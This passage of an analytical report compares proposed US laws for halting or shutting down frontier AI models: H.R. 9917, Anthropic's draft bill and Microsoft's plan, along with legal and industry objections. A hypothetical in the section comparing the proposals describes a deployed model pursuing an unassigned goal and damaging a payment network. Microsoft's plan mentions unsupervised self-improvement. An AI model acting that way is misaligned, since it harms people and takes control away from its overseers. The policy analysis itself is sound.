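| Court review | After the order takes effect | Before any halt |
| Length of a halt | No end date | Depends on the court's order |
| Exempt | Companies earning under $500 million from covered systems, cheaper systems, non-commercial use | Models below the frontier |

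The draft would also override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting by frontier developers. Hashim adds that its wording would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risks. California published recommendations on November 18 for strengthening its own framework, but under Anthropic's wording it could not give state officials the power to suspend a model over those risks.

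### Microsoft's plan

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, announced the company's plan on December 8 and asked Congress to pass a law in the first half of 2027. *Microsoft calls for urgent action to legally restrict AI before a 'crisis'* (Goldman, CNN, 2026) called his appeal the most urgent yet from a big technology company.

Microsoft wants government officials to test frontier models before release and to be able to halt any they judge too dangerous, according to Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law*. The testing would apply only at the "true frontier" and would exclude open-weight models. Smith would also bar private companies from building AI applications designed to break encryption, and from letting AI systems improve themselves with unlimited computing power and no meaningful human oversight.

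Microsoft's proposed trigger for emergency powers is much broader than Anthropic's. A bill based on it would need a legal test for "too dangerous," a limit on how long a halt could last, and a way to challenge the halt in court. Without these, the bill would give officials roughly the discretion they used in June, with firmer legal backing.

Microsoft, one of the largest cloud providers, also wants Congress to require cloud providers to carry out risk-based checks on their customers (Abdullahi, 2026, *Microsoft Urges Congress to Pass AI Safety Legislation in Early 2027*). Trump and Biden both ordered similar rules for foreign customers, but Commerce never finished them.

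### Two cases that separate the proposals

Suppose government testers find a week before a model's launch that it can guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen. Homeland Security could not act under H.R. 9917 because no incident has occurred. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce could go to court, but the developer could argue that the threat is not imminent because nobody is known to be planning an attack. Microsoft's plan would let officials hold back the release.

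In a second hypothetical case, a model already on sale pursues a goal nobody gave it and does $150 million of damage to a payment network. H.R. 9917 would allow a shutdown order the same day. Anthropic's draft would allow one only if Commerce could show that a much larger loss was about to follow. Microsoft's plan focuses on stopping releases, so it fits this case less well than the first.

Speed also matters, because an automated cyberattack could spread in hours and even a quick court ruling can take weeks. In the Pentagon dispute, Judge Rita Lin blocked one of the designations against Anthropic 17 days after the company sued. Congress could let officials halt a model immediately and make the order expire unless a judge extended it. Similarly, a restraining order that a federal judge issues without hearing the other side normally lasts no more than 14 days.

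### Why a company might want a law

While its models were still offline, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted it to do so through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts," according to Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026). The company said that applying Commerce's standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments."

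A defined trigger would help a company plan, because a developer that knows the legal test can evaluate its models against it, fix any problems and keep the evidence. It would also help the company's customers, who may hesitate to build a product on a model that could suddenly become unavailable. More than a hundred executives and security leaders, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the administration to lift the June restriction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*.

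Court review matters more to Anthropic than to most companies. HSF Kramer noted that Anthropic chose to cooperate with the government over the June order instead of suing. A lawsuit would have been risky because Congress exempted most export control decisions from ordinary judicial review. Rozenshtein, the law professor who had analyzed the Pentagon's threat, called the legal authority for the order "plausible" in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic's draft would instead make the government go to court first and prove its case.

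A single federal law would also spare developers from following different rules in California, New York and Illinois, and it would bind their competitors too. Just Security observed that nobody knew why Commerce had singled out Anthropic's models in June. Even where nobody suspects unfair treatment, a company that delays a risky model on its own can lose customers to a rival that does not. A law that delays both companies removes much of that disadvantage.

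Microsoft's reasons overlap with these. In July, Smith told Fortune that Washington had been right to act on a real security concern about Fable, but that the administration was regulating frontier AI without the tools it needed. But Microsoft supported federal controls before the events of 2026. In the company's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, Smith backed a Senate framework with an independent body to license advanced models. The June shutdown can therefore explain why Microsoft made its request when it did, but it is a weaker explanation for why the company wants federal controls at all.

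### Would the rules protect large companies?

The rival explanation is that established developers want rules their smaller competitors can't afford. While he was Trump's AI czar, David Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering," according to the Washington Examiner. Another Examiner article, *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war*, argued that the June order might bring Anthropic what it had always wanted, a system in which the government must approve new models.

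The proposals' details give this explanation limited support. H.R. 9917 exempts companies with less than $500 million in relevant revenue, and Microsoft would exempt open-weight models to spare smaller developers rules they can't meet. Neither proposal would burden start-ups much. The revenue threshold could still discourage a mid-sized company from growing past it, and customers might trust a model more if the government had tested it.

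The charge that companies want rules to keep competitors out fits Anthropic's draft least well, because its light requirements would do little to exclude them. Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves, and the developers they assess could pay them. In a post Hashim quotes, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said such auditors would compete to offer the "least bothersome" audits at the lowest price.

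A more convincing explanation is that Anthropic wanted protection from the government. It had lost its Pentagon business and then, for a time, its best models. Hashim quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic worries more about enforcement against itself than about whether the government can enforce rules on everyone. The clause barring every other agency from suspending a model supports his view. But that clause might not have prevented the June shutdown, which formally began as a license requirement for foreign users. Congress would have to mention export controls to be sure of preventing another shutdown of that kind.

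### Objections from safety advocates

Some of the harshest criticism of Anthropic's draft came from people who want the government to be able to stop the deployment of dangerous models. They compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July after releasing a discussion draft in June. That bill would also give the government this power, but it sets standards for the outside evaluators.

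Hashim argues that Anthropic's version might make dangerous models harder to stop than they are now. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the draft made him "viscerally angry." He pointed out that the judge would have to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it available. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe, so stronger rules would need another act of Congress.

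Calvin's point about the one-sided instruction is hard to rebut. A judge would probably consider the danger anyway, since Commerce would have to prove it, but a neutral law would list both kinds of harm. The complaint that the draft makes models harder to stop is also correct, though the same requirement for proof in court that will sometimes delay a justified halt will also sometimes prevent an arbitrary one. Which effect matters more depends on how much one trusts the officials who would otherwise decide.

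Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, promised to revise the draft bill's wording on state laws, which he called "not precise enough." He said the company had written the draft because congressional offices wanted to see its policy ideas as a bill, and that the draft left out some things Anthropic would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that people circulate a bill to show what they are asking for. He thought the company was offering to fix details without acknowledging the central problem.

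### Objections to any shutdown power

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers have left it "dangerously unclear" who can shut a system off, what the order covers and when it is justified. H.R. 9917 specifies who can order a shutdown. It is weak on when an order is justified, because several triggers involve no harm, and one depends on whether the developer or operator intended the goal that a model pursued. The scope of an order is also uncertain, because shutting down one model could disable every hospital or bank service built on it. The bill directs Homeland Security to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules, and suggests moving users to a backup or an earlier version of the model.

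Supporters of the bill reply that no law now guarantees a developer can shut its own systems down. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares the requirement to the brakes that let a car go fast, arguing that companies able to control their agents will sell them more easily. Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. These are good reasons to make companies install an off switch, but they do much less to settle when the government should be allowed to use it, the question Klaassen and Frazier ask.

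The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londoño, 2026) argues that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and therefore puts constitutionally protected expression at risk. An earlier Cato analysis of the Obernolte–Trahan draft cited the unexplained June shutdown as a reason to examine the bill's effects on speech closely. For example, a company awaiting permission for a launch might soften its model's answers about the president without being asked.

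The best reply is that the House bill (H.R. 9917) and Anthropic's draft both tie the power to physical danger, financial damage or loss of control, and neither lists political content as a trigger. A company could still sue over retaliation, as Anthropic did successfully in California after the Pentagon blacklisted it. This reply is stronger for Anthropic's draft than for H.R. 9917, which would require a company to obey before any judge had seen the evidence. It is weakest for a broad power to stop whatever officials consider too dangerous.

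Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, who testified against Biden's order in 2024, opposed the June shutdown even though they dislike Anthropic's approach to regulation. They warned that unexplained interventions would make companies "slow-walk new models," according to R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*. A statute with clear triggers would address part of that complaint, but not Thierer's broader objection to requiring developers to get the government's permission.

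Opposition within the industry is harder to gauge. The executives who wrote to the administration in June objected to one order, not to a future statute, but their argument that the order took the best models away from people defending computer systems would apply to any long halt. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg lobbied against even a voluntary review in May, so they have reason to resist a compulsory one. Trade associations such as TechNet and CCIA opposed California's SB 53 unless legislators amended it, and a shutdown power would burden their members far more than SB 53's disclosures.

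### Which objections from 2023 would remain?

A statute would answer the critics' main legal argument against Biden's order, which was that Congress had never given the president the power he used. Courts would no longer have to decide whether a law about industrial production covers AI safety, and the major questions doctrine would be hard to invoke if Congress granted the power explicitly. Critics also could not complain that the president had bypassed Congress. A later president could decline to use the power but could not revoke it.

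H.R. 9917 also exempts the information companies submit from federal and state public records laws, a protection the business associations requested in 2024. Hackers could still steal the information, so the objection that collecting it creates a target for foreign governments would remain.

The constitutional objections would also remain, because the First and Fifth Amendments bind Congress as well as the president. A shutdown could cost a company far more than a confidential report would, so the company would have more reason to claim compensation. It might not win, because courts have long let governments stop dangerous uses of property without compensating the owners.

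A threshold in dollars would also have the problem of measuring which models are dangerous. On Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40% of their peak speed, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours. If each hour cost $1.44, the total would be $100 million, and the House bill's threshold for a single training run would match Biden's. As computing gets cheaper, $100 million buys more operations, so the threshold in operations would rise unless Homeland Security lowered it. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, and the bill might not cover some of them. However, its wording covers the computing used to develop a system, so it might count experiments as well as the final run.

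In 2024, Republican Senators Ted Cruz and John Thune worked to stop Biden from using the Defense Production Act to support new AI testing rules. By October 2026, they had drafted a bill on catastrophic AI risks with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, according to The News International.
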